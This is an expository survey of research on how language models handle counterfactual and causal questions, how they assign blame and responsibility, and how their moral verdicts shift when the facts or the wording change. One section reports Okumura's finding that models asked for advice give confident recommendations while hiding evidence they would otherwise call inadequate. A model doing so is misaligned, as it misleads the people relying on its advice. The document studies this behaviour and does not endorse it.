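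In the code-based versions, a model reads a short Python function and has to give its output. In one variant, the model has to suppose that a piece of text in the program had been a random string of the same length. It can't rely on general knowledge about the world, because it has to work through the altered program line by line.

Another approach tests consistency without needing an answer key. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, compared models' answers to factual questions, such as whether a number is divisible by another, with their answers to counterfactual versions, to see whether the two fit together. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, use a simpler check that they call *double counterfactual consistency*:

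1. The model answers the original question. (The woman earns $18.)
2. It changes a premise and answers again. (With 6 eggs in the muffins, she earns $14.)
3. It undoes the change and answers a third time. The answer should be $18 again.

The researchers applied this check to six fairly small open models. On grade-school math, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent, which suggests that they remembered some answers but couldn't handle changes to the question. On code questions, models were generally consistent more often than they were accurate. Models often failed the check because they didn't undo the change correctly. When models retried until their first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average, most became more accurate on altered math questions.

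A model can pass the consistency check without reasoning well, either by being consistently wrong or by repeating its first answer. Lin and colleagues saw this repetition in a model they had deliberately trained for too long on the consistency reward.

### Open-ended questions

Questions about real events rarely come with a list of causes. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 such questions, including "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" They collected the questions from websites including Quora and *xkcd What If*. About half are about science and technology, and most of the others are about history and society. Each question has many reasonable answers, so a model's score depends on how well it explains its answer.

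GPT-5.4 graded each answer in two ways. For the process score, it broke the answer into claims, identified the causal links between them, and checked whether the text clearly supported each link. For the rubric score, it rated the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether it stuck to the premise and covered the main mechanisms. The final score was the average of the two, out of 100.

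GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The other four models scored between 52 and 56.3. All six had higher process scores on science than on history and society. GPT-5.5, for example, got 72.8 on science and 57.4 on history and society.

The researchers then looked at the weak answers, meaning those that scored below 60. An answer could have several faults, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

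| Fault | GPT-5.5 | The other five models |
|---|---|---|
| A causal step is missing or unsupported | 49.3% | 59.9–70.3% |
| The chain of consequences breaks up | 42.0% | 37.0–55.3% |
| The answer doesn't explain how something would happen | 18.8% | 29.7–57.2% |
| The answer misses requirements specific to the question | 15.9% | 27.5–54.5% |
| The answer drifts away from the premise | 14.5% | 30.3–38.8% |

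GPT-5.5's least common fault was drifting from the premise, a problem close to the one Yamin and colleagues found. Its weak answers more often accepted the premise and named plausible consequences without explaining how the premise would lead to them. Such an answer can be persuasive even if its author hasn't worked out whether the first event would lead to the last.

A score of 64.62 is hard to interpret without a score for human experts on the same questions. The grading instructions were also strict. GPT-5.4 had to reject a causal link if the text merely made it plausible, and to choose the lower of two ratings when in doubt. Human reviewers found that about one in ten of the links the grader picked out was invalid to begin with, so some of the rejected links may not have been the models' fault. The process score measures whether an answer supports its own causal claims, not whether those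 claims are true.

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the scores. GPT-5.4's grades correlated well with human grades (0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders). Because GPT-5.4 might favor a model from its own family, Wang and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking didn't change, and the final scores moved by an average of 0.63 points.

### Asking for advice instead of an assessment

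Sometimes the right response to a causal question is that the evidence can't settle it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models recognize this in six invented cases about companies adopting AI. In each case, two things were correlated, but the evidence didn't show that one caused the other. Four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw the same figures in two settings, one where the prompt asked for academic scrutiny and one where it asked for practical advice.

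In the academic setting, the models declined to draw a causal conclusion and explained why in 91.7% to 100% of their responses. In the practical setting, they did so in only 6.7% to 18.3%. When the prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, the models remained cautious in only one of 200 responses.

A good adviser may reasonably recommend something on incomplete evidence without a long list of caveats. But a reader who gets a confident recommendation can't tell that the model would have called the evidence inadequate if asked differently. When Okumura followed up by asking the models to reconsider the judgment in terms of causal relationships, between 71.4% and 100% of the responses were suitably cautious. So the models could identify the problem, but they usually didn't mention it when asked for advice.

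In a case like the nurse's, a researcher might ask a model whether the ward's records show that missed doses cause deaths, while a manager would more likely ask what to do about the nurse. If the pattern in Okumura's business cases also holds in hospitals, the model would be much less likely to tell the manager that sicker patients may have missed more doses.

### Where models differ from people

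People aren't perfectly reliable at causal reasoning either. Suppose either a missed dose or a hidden infection could have caused a patient's death. After learning that the patient had an infection, we should think a missed dose less likely than before, because the infection could explain the death by itself. Psychologists call this *explaining away*, and people tend to do too little of it. They also tend to let news about one cause change their view of another, even when the two are independent and they don't yet know whether the effect occurred.

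Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models the same 11 tasks that 48 New York University students had done in an earlier study. Each task described two possible causes of an effect in weather, economics or sociology and asked for a probability. The tasks aren't counterfactual questions, but Pearl's first step in answering one requires the same kind of inference from an outcome to its hidden causes.

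Most of the models lacked the human biases. When the students learned that the other cause was present, they lowered their estimates by only about 10 percentage points, while most models lowered theirs considerably more. Most models also treated independent causes as independent, which the students often failed to do.

The tasks didn't include enough figures to determine the correct probability, so a larger drop isn't necessarily a better answer. The models mostly treated the two stated causes as the only ones, while the students seemed to allow for unstated causes. Dettki and colleagues point out that the instructions didn't specify which approach to take. The models' approach is right for CLadder and CounterBench, where the question lists every cause. It could be a serious mistake on a hospital ward, where a patient may die of a cause that isn't in their chart.

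The researchers also added irrelevant sentences to the tasks. This weakened explaining away in many models, though asking them to think step by step mostly restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same pattern of answers in all eight versions of the test. The irrelevant sentences affected smaller and older models more.

### Strength in mathematics

Language models' skill at mathematics is another reason to suspect that their chance-level scores on CounterBench reflect how the researchers asked the questions. In 2025, Xu and colleagues cited unprecedented results by models such as OpenAI's o3 on benchmarks that included FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and newer models have done much better. A system that can solve such problems should be able to follow six made-up causes from Nuv to Wrox.

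Mathematical skill is weaker evidence that a model can answer open-ended questions. Math problems state their assumptions, as do the questions in CLadder. WhatIfBench doesn't list the relevant causes, so a model has to decide which ones matter and what would have stayed the same. In Okumura's cases, it also has to notice that the evidence is insufficient. Strong models still do poorly on WhatIfBench and Okumura's cases, though these are also the tests where a perfect score is hardest to interpret.

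None of these tests includes the latest models. The most recent one tested is GPT-5.6 Sol, and developers have since released stronger systems. Wang and colleagues found that models' ranks on WhatIfBench closely matched their ranks on a general index of AI ability (a correlation of 0.94, against 0.37 for CounterBench), so scores on open-ended questions will probably rise as models improve. Improvement in consistency is less certain, since Okumura found that all four models rarely stayed cautious when giving advice, with no significant difference between them.

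## How language models assign cause, responsibility and blame

CLadder's question about the candle has a correct answer, but a question about how much blame someone deserves often has no answer that everyone accepts. A language model that disagrees with people about blame therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Suppose a nurse forgets a dose, and the chart shows that the patient would have died even with it. If a model blames the nurse for the death because the dose would have worked, it has a fact wrong. If it rates the nurse's responsibility "low" where two experts chose "medium", it may be weighing the same facts differently. Most research on this subject measures agreement with people, so a low score can reflect either factual errors or differences in weighing the facts.

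### Blame for a failed lift

In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues used a fictional game show to find out what models base their verdicts on. Two contestants try to lift a box together. A contestant's *strength* is the most force they can exert, their *effort* is the percentage of that strength they use, and their *force* is strength times effort. The box goes up if the contestants' combined force at least equals its weight.

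Suppose the box weighs 8. Mia has a strength of 4 and uses 75% of it, while Leo has a strength of 10 and uses 30%. Each exerts a force of 3, and their combined force of 6 is too little to lift the box. The researchers compared the models' answers with several formulas for dividing the blame. Under the force formula, people who exert more force deserve less blame, so Mia and Leo are equally to blame. Under the effort formula, people who hold back a larger share of their strength deserve more blame, so Leo, who held back 70%, is more to blame than Mia, who held back 25%.

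A third formula uses counterfactuals. It considers every level of effort above the actual one, treats them all as equally likely, and asks how often trying harder would have lifted the box:

1. Hold Leo's force at 3 and raise Mia's effort. Even at full strength she brings the total only to 7, so her chance of changing the outcome is 0.
2. Hold Mia's force at 3 and raise Leo's effort. He needs a force of 5, or 50% effort. Of the 70 whole percentages above 30%, 51 are high enough, so his chance is 51/70, or about 0.73.
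3. Average each contestant's own chance with one minus the partner's chance. Mia gets (0 + 0.27)/2, or about 0.14, and Leo gets (0.73 + 1)/2, or about 0.86.

| Formula | Mia's blame | Leo's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Effort | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Counterfactual effort | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Average of effort and counterfactual effort | 0.19 | 0.78 |

The average in the last row best fit people's ratings of 55 such lifts from an earlier study (r = .92 for failed lifts and .90 for successful ones). So people consider both how hard someone tried and whether trying harder would have helped. When they handed out bonuses instead of blame or credit, effort alone fit the bonuses best (r = .98 and .97).

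GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 assigned blame differently from people. When two contestants exerted the same force, as Mia and Leo did, the models blamed them about equally, while people blamed the stronger one, who had held back. When two contestants tried equally hard, people blamed them about equally, but the models put more blame on the weaker one.

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Actual or counterfactual?*, extended the comparison to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The force formula gave the best overall account of seven of them. These are some of the correlations:

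| Model | Failed lifts: force | Failed lifts: average formula | Successful lifts: force | Successful lifts: average formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −.38 | −.33 | .90 | .75 |
| GPT-4 | .71 | .34 | .82 | .79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | .62 | .38 | .79 | .82 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .41 | .43 | .85 | .85 |

For most of these models, the two formulas fit successful lifts about equally well, so the evidence that a model's answers follow force comes mainly from failed lifts. Within each company's models, the larger ones tended to agree more with people about failures, but force usually remained the better predictor.

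Xiang and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at working out how more effort could have made a failed lift succeed than how less effort could have made a successful one fail. But a model might be able to work out the effect of more effort and still not treat it as relevant to blame. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, partly because the models had to reply with a single number and so couldn't write out a calculation like the one for Leo.

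Blaming Mia and Leo equally isn't a miscalculation, since one could hold that responsibility depends on what people contribute, a view that resembles the idea that causing is producing. That defense works better for successful lifts than for failed ones. When a lift fails, nobody produces anything, and the box stays down because the contestants didn't exert enough force. This makes a failed lift more like an omission, which production accounts handle badly. It is also hard to see why a weaker contestant who tried just as hard should get more of the blame.

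All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are a poor guide to what current systems do.

### Newer models and thousands of stories

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (October 2026) tested 32 more recent models on a benchmark of 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows but picks that building anyway, and the soldier who fires knows too. For each of the three, the models answer one question about how far that person should be held responsible for the workers' injuries and another about how far that person should be blamed. The possible answers are "high", "medium", "low" and "no".

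Other stories come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Two psychology experts answered every question independently and gave the same answer 86.8% of the time. The researchers kept only the questions the experts agreed on.

Grok-4.3 had the best overall score, matching the experts' exact answer 58% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 41% on responsibility and 31% on blame. The models tested included cheaper ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the strongest current systems from the same companies. Among the open models, larger ones generally agreed more with the experts.

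Much of the gap could come from disagreement about where "medium" ends and "high" begins. The experts had a guide that defined each label, and they practiced on trial questions and clarified borderline cases. The prompts gave models only the four labels. Models also did better at ranking the people in a story than at choosing the exact label, at least for blame. On average, they matched the experts' exact answers less often for blame (39.8%) than for responsibility (43.1%), but their rankings were closer to the experts' for blame. A model might agree that the platoon leader deserves more blame than the general but disagree about how much each deserves.

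Yu and colleagues also gave a simple program the correct values of five factors from psychological theories of blame, along with fixed rules for combining them. It matched the experts on only 46.9% of blame questions. So reproducing the experts' verdicts requires knowing how they weighed the factors as well as the factors' values.

The five factors are:

- *Intention*: whether the person did the act deliberately, even if they didn't intend the harm.
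- *Voluntariness*: whether they acted freely, and not under orders or pressure.
- *Foreknowledge*: whether they foresaw the harm or should have.
- *Controllability*: whether they had the practical means to prevent it.
- *Obligation*: whether they had a duty to prevent it.

One of the four prompts told models to go through these factors before answering. The others asked for an immediate answer, for step-by-step reasoning, or for a first answer followed by a review. These are the averages across all models and both kinds of question:

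| Prompt | Exact agreement | Agreement on ranking (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.5% | .373 |
| Reason step by step | 43.1% | .397 |
| Answer, then review | 40.3% | .337 |
| Go through the five factors | 41.9% | .387 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised agreement with the experts by less than three points on average. On CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score by more than 20 points. Reasoning would probably help more here if models mostly disagreed with the experts because they hadn't worked something out. The comparison is rough, since it involves different models, and some of those in the newer test may reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Some models also gained much more than the average. Kimi K2.5's agreement on blame rose from 51.1% with the direct prompt to 58.5% with the five factors.

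### Altering a model's internal state

A model's answers don't show which factors it used to reach them. Yu and colleagues examined the internal computation of five small open models, each with between about 1 and 8 billion adjustable numbers. A language model processes text in stages called *layers*, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists just before the model gave its verdict, then trained a *probe*, a simple program that predicts from the lists whether a factor is present in the story. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

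Most probes beat guessing in the middle and later layers. For intention and obligation, they approached 90% in the three largest of the five models, where they also mostly did better than a program that looked only at letter patterns in the story. That advantage was less consistent in the two smallest models, so the probes there may have picked up little more than wording.

A probe might detect information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore changed the numbers in the direction that a probe associated with a factor, and checked what happened to the verdict:

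1. Let the model reason about the story until it is about to give its verdict.
2. Push the numbers in one layer toward "this person had a duty to prevent the harm", or away from it.
3. Let the model finish, and see whether the verdict becomes harsher or milder as expected.
4. Repeat with a push of the same size in a random direction, and with one from a probe trained on scrambled labels.

A factor passed if the push worked as expected on significantly more than half of the questions, compared with the unaltered model and with both kinds of control. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Foreknowledge and voluntariness passed in some models and layers. Controllability, the factor closest to "could have prevented it", passed least often and only at isolated layers.

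As Yu and colleagues point out, failing the test doesn't prove that a model ignores a factor. Small models might store information about whether anyone could have prevented the harm in a form that a simple probe can't capture. There is also reason to expect controllability to do badly even in a judge who reasons as people do. In the path model of blame, the capacity to prevent an outcome matters only when the outcome was unintended, and a factor that matters in only some cases could easily fail a test that requires most verdicts to change.

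Larger models may also have trouble judging responsibility when the person couldn't have prevented the harm. GPT-5-mini matched the experts 48% of the time in such cases, compared with 62% when the person could have prevented it. For Grok-4.3, the figures were 47% and 62%. The two groups contain different stories, so something other than controllability could explain the difference.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

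Earlier experiments looked more directly at counterfactuals. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers and asked 25 people for a yes-or-no answer about each. Some questions were about whether someone caused an outcome, and others about whether an act was morally permissible. People were closely divided on 75 stories, so the researchers counted "ambiguous" as a third answer. GPT-4, the best model overall, matched people on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones.

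In some of the moral stories, the victims would have suffered the harm whatever the agent did. People tend to find such harm less bad. Nie and colleagues measured how much more often a model permitted harm in these stories than in those where the harm was avoidable. The difference was much larger for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an early Claude than for the other models, which suggests that the first three took account of what would have happened otherwise. But the two groups of stories could differ in other ways, such as how many people were in danger.

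Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) dealt with that problem in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* by changing one fact at a time. In one of their stories, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park. To improve it, she has to close it for a while, which will upset residents. In one version, residents can keep using the park if Noor does nothing. In another, they will lose access anyway because the city has ordered construction there.

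The researchers gave ten such stories to 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2. People found acts like Noor's more permissible when the harm was inevitable, and were less inclined to say the agent intended it. Both models' ratings moved in the same directions. Inevitability affected people's judgments of permissibility more than twice as much as whether the harm was a means to the good outcome or a side effect. Whether the agent caused the harm or failed to stop someone else from causing it had no clear effect on the judgments of people or either model.

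These models responded to a counterfactual, but the story stated it, so they didn't have to work it out.

The ratings of intention also show why agreement with people isn't proof of a good judgment. If Noor closes the park as a means to improving it, she seems to intend the closure whether or not the city would have closed it anyway. So when people and models both rated the closure as less intentional in the version where it was inevitable, they may have made the same mistake. Even the ratings of permissibility are open to dispute, since a murderer wouldn't be excused because someone else was ready to kill the victim.

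### Giving a model a theory of causation

If models judge causes differently from people because they don't know which questions to ask, a theory could supply the questions. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, built a procedure around the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition:

1. The model lists the events in a story, whether each one happened, and in what order.
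2. For each possible cause, it judges whether the event meets the definition, whether it was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm, and whether someone did it knowingly.
3. A set of rules turns these judgments into a yes or no.

In one story, Janet's job is to oil a factory's machines, and she forgets one. Kate works in human resources and has no duty to oil machines, but she knows how. She notices that Janet forgot and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. It wouldn't have broken down if Kate had oiled it, but the same is true of anyone else who could have oiled it. Under the rules, Kate's failure to oil it counts as a cause because she knowingly let the breakdown happen. People in the original experiment also judged that she was a cause, even though she had no duty to act.

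On the researchers' own benchmark of 1,093 stories, the procedure raised GPT-4's agreement with the expected answers from 63.8% to 71.8%, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 57.1% to 69.7%. This comparison favors the procedure because GPT-4o wrote 930 of the stories by adapting others, and the researchers checked that the expected answers followed from the same rules the procedure uses. The older set of stories they started from is a better test because its answers come from experiments with people. GPT-4's score on the causal questions in that set rose from 62.5% to 74.6%, and the other five models tested also improved.

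With the procedure, every model beat the average person, who scored 69.6% on the older set. The expected answer is whatever the majority said, so when people split 51 to 49, almost half of them count as wrong. A model can therefore beat the average person by predicting the majority more reliably, without understanding causes better than people do.

Zhang and colleagues checked which intermediate judgments affected whether each model's final answer was right. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 72B showed roughly the pattern the theory implies. GPT-4, which scored highest, relied heavily on whether an event was necessary for the outcome and little on whether it met the full definition. That amounts to using the but-for test, which would be a serious weakness in cases of preemption. So a model can reach the answers people give without following the theory in its instructions.

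### Responsible but not penalized

Blame can affect how people treat the person blamed. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) studies this effect with stories about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behavior, while Patient B has drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study.

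People and models gave almost identical average ratings when asked whether Patient B was responsible for the harmful behavior (4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale). But when asked who should get the kidney in one version of the story, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, while models did so only 9.4% of the time with reasoning on and 24.7% with it off. Most models decided at random almost every time. Models also agreed more strongly than people that it would be unfair to decide based on Patient B's behavior (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

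This looks like moral disagreement rather than a mistake. Hosseini and colleagues examined the reasoning of models that rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. In most cases, the model acknowledged the responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness. Turning reasoning on made most models rate the patient as more responsible, but it didn't make them more likely to deny the patient a kidney. Many people would defend the same position, since someone can hold smokers responsible for smoking without thinking that hospitals should punish them for it.

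GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people. This difference is harder to defend, because the patients were otherwise alike and no obvious principle would favor Patient B.

People's ratings barely changed when the story varied what Patient B could have known about the risks. The models, however, held Patient B much less responsible if the patient had no easy way to find out or had been given false information, and only slightly less responsible if the patient didn't know but could easily have learned. This pattern is closer to how people judged Rose, who parked in a reserved space, than to how they judged the kidney patients. The models gave more weight than people did to a fact that seems morally relevant, given the common view that people deserve less blame for harm they couldn't have foreseen.

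A doctor who asks one of these models whether a patient is responsible for an illness will probably get a familiar answer. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the doctor might then wrongly expect the model's treatment advice to follow from that answer.

### Who supplies the alternatives

In all these tests, the researchers or the story supply most of the alternatives. A contestant could only have put in more or less effort, and the kidney could only go to Patient A, to Patient B, or to one of them at random. In a real inquiry, someone has to think of the alternatives, including less obvious ones such as putting a second nurse on the ward.

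Fränken and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their stories, which gives some idea of how an older model handled part of this task. For each story, GPT-4 had to invent an act, a harm that the act requires, a good outcome, and an outside cause that would bring about the harm anyway. In Noor's story, the outside cause is the city's construction order, which is plausible. But GPT-4 didn't reliably distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, so the researchers had it write those two kinds of story separately. A person supervised that stage, and GPT-4 then wrote the remaining variations unsupervised.

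Finding possible causes that a story already mentions is easier. Models using Zhang and colleagues' procedure correctly identified 94% to 97% of them. This result doesn't show whether a model would identify a possible cause that the story leaves out, such as the reason the ward had only one nurse that night.

The alternatives a model mentions can affect how much readers blame someone, even if everything it writes is true. In Kovacevic and colleagues' second experiment, people held the wrongdoer less responsible after thinking about the victim's options instead of the wrongdoer's. A model that helps a manager review a patient's death might write that the patient could have pressed the call button, or that the nurse could have checked the chart. Both statements might be true, but a manager who reads only the first will probably blame the nurse less.

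## Whether models' moral verdicts follow the facts that matter

A language model can agree with people about who is to blame and still be a poor judge, if its verdicts don't change when the facts change. Such a judge lacks understanding as the philosopher Alison Hills described it in 2009. On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reasons in their own words and reach the right verdict about a similar case in which the reasons are different. Someone who simply trusts a friend's word that the act is wrong may know that it is, but that knowledge doesn't give them either ability.

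A judge could have this understanding without reasoning about counterfactuals, like the ward manager who relied on a pathologist. If one patient's chart shows that a missed dose would have saved them and another's shows that the patient was beyond help, the manager can reach the right verdict about each nurse just by responding to the charts.

The sensitivity requirement is weaker than Hills's account, because it covers only the verdict and not the explanation.

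### Two ways to fail

Researchers test a model's sensitivity by changing one feature of a case and checking whether the verdict changes. Suppose a nurse on the evening shift forgets to give a patient a dose, and the patient dies. The chart shows that the dose would have saved the patient, and the model blames the nurse for the death.

| Change to the case | Right response | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse was on the morning shift | Still blame the nurse for the death | The verdict moves when it should not |
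| The chart shows that the patient would have died anyway | Stop blaming the nurse for the death | The verdict stays when it should move |

A model that blames the nurse in every case would get a perfect score in a study that changes only irrelevant details, because its verdict never changes. If a study changes only relevant facts, it could fail to detect that a model also reacts to irrelevant ones, such as the nurse's shift.

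Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so researchers also need to know how often a verdict changes when the case stays the same. Deciding which facts matter is itself a moral judgment. Hardly anyone thinks the nurse's shift matters, but people disagree about whether it is all right to break a rule for a relative when it would be wrong to break it for a stranger.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

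Most studies look for verdicts that move when they should not. In a large one, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one model rewrite the posts and asked four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault. These are the shares of verdicts that flipped:

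| Change to the post | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Remove a sentence | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Add a cue about who was right, such as what the narrator's friends thought | 10.8% |
| Keep the first person but drop the forum's slang | 21.3% |
| Retell the story in the third person | 27.3% |

When the models judged the same unaltered post three times, they gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts, depending on the model. So the flips after trivial changes may just be the models' ordinary randomness.

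The flips after a change of narrator are too frequent for that explanation. But some of them may come from the instructions, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also adapted to each format. In a separate test, asking models to explain their verdict before giving it flipped 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts. That figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the sample deliberately included as many unstable kinds of verdict as stable ones. The researchers also acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate someone's actions seem, which would be morally relevant.

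The added cues are even harder to classify. In one post, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. The researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he didn't think he was. Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. His confidence isn't evidence about what happened, though a reader might reasonably find him less sympathetic. If he had added that he often did this, the models could well have been right to blame him more.

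Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested more plainly irrelevant additions. They put a short emotional story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before a moral question. On easy questions, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by about 30 percentage points on average. Most of that drop had little to do with emotion, because no model was more than 9 points worse after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. Emotion mattered much more when the models judged other people's everyday behavior. In those cases, Gemma 3 4B was 53 points more likely to call an act wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one.

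Both of those models are very small. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, consistently showed smaller effects, so the biggest numbers are weak evidence about frontier systems. Some of the shifts may also come from models predicting what the user will do instead of judging what they should do. In its written reasoning about one case, Qwen3 4B suggested that an earlier bad experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and so affected the decision. That is a sensible thing to consider when predicting a decision, but it doesn't help with the moral judgment. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two of them.

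If models go wrong because they answer too quickly, letting them reason first should change their verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five newer models with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, and again with more reasoning. The verdict changed in only 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. All five models already agreed on 79 of the scenarios, which left little room for improvement. Claude also reasoned very little even when allowed more, using an average of 33 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

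This comparison changes how the model answers but not the case, so it can't detect either error. But some of Madur's scenarios came in several versions. Ten cases were each described in two different wordings, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of them, with or without reasoning. Another ten cases each came in three versions that differed in a personal characteristic such as race, religion or criminal record. DeepSeek-V3.1 was inconsistent on three of these cases without reasoning and on one with it. Not every inconsistency is a mistake, because a criminal record might sometimes matter, though race hardly ever should. These results are also imprecise because there were only ten cases of each kind.

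### Changes that should matter

To test whether models change their verdicts when they should, researchers have to change something relevant in the dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

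These models evidently do change their verdicts, but it is debatable whether they were right to. The researchers tried to keep the outcomes the same in every version, so a judge who had fully understood the original case would have little reason to change their mind when a new version spelled out the benefits or mentioned terrified screams. Replacing strangers with family does alter the facts, but moral theories differ on whether that justifies breaking a rule. The study can therefore identify a model that never responds to such changes, but it can't show that a response was correct.

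Sauter and Schirmer compared the models with 132 people, whom they surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas. The change to family moved people's verdicts most (12.2 points) and the explicit benefits moved them least (8.3 points), whereas most models reacted most strongly to the benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original cases didn't necessarily change their verdicts as people did. GPT-4o mini matched people on 65% of the original cases and OpenHermes, an older, smaller model, on only 35%, yet OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's for two of the three kinds of change. Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank the models with confidence. But the result is a reason to be wary of studies that score a model only by how often it agrees with people, since agreement on a fixed set of cases is weak evidence of what the model would do if the facts changed.

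Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, looked for both errors in the same cases. They had nine models make a decision in three simulated jobs. In one, a technical-support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down as too expensive. Each job came in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and the models faced each combination 100 times. For the upgrade, the stakes were the price, which ranged from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension.

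Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, which is how a sensitive judge should behave. GPT-5.4 became less likely to recommend it as the price rose, but then more likely again at the highest price, which is hard to justify. To measure such reversals, the researchers divided the overall change by the total movement along the way. If $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the rates at the five levels, the score is roughly

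$$M=\frac{|p_5-p_1|}{|p_2-p_1|+|p_3-p_2|+|p_4-p_3|+|p_5-p_4|}$$

If a model's rates are 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 35%, they move 85 points in total but end 55 points from where they started, so the model scores 55/85, or about 0.65. Of the 27 combinations of model and job, 22 scored at least 0.9. This measure detects only reversals, so a model also gets a perfect score of 1 if its rate never changes or moves steadily in the wrong direction.

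Another part of the experiment tests more directly whether a model changes its verdict when it should. The researchers added a fact that settles the dilemma, so that everyone affected wants the same thing and the relevant authority allows it. In the job at a financial company, a prospective customer asks how the company uses personal data, and the agent can either answer directly or link to the online policy. Without an added fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered directly, which is defensible. But it often still did so in a version where the legal team warns that the internal documents contain errors and the customer would rather read the policy online. Across all the settled versions of this job, Claude chose correctly only about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 was right every time in those versions, even though its choices in the unsettled version were unstable.

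Rewording alone also had large effects. At one level of stakes, two wordings of the same job produced rates 99 points apart for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. The same Claude model gave matching verdicts for at least nine of Madur's ten pairs. These results are compatible because Libert and colleagues wrote dilemmas with two defensible answers and reported the largest gap they found. When a model is nearly evenly split between the answers, a small change in wording can change its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results fit this explanation, since verdicts flipped most often on posts where a model was already inconsistent.

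In both parts of the experiment, someone told the model the decisive fact. Similarly, when Fränken and colleagues varied whether a harm was inevitable, their stories stated whether it was.

### Noticing what matters

A model's moral verdict can't reflect facts that the model overlooks. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' ethical abilities and found that the vast majority use scenarios that already highlight the relevant facts. Such scenarios do little to test whether a model can pick out those facts from irrelevant details, such as the meals, visitors and room changes in a real patient's chart.

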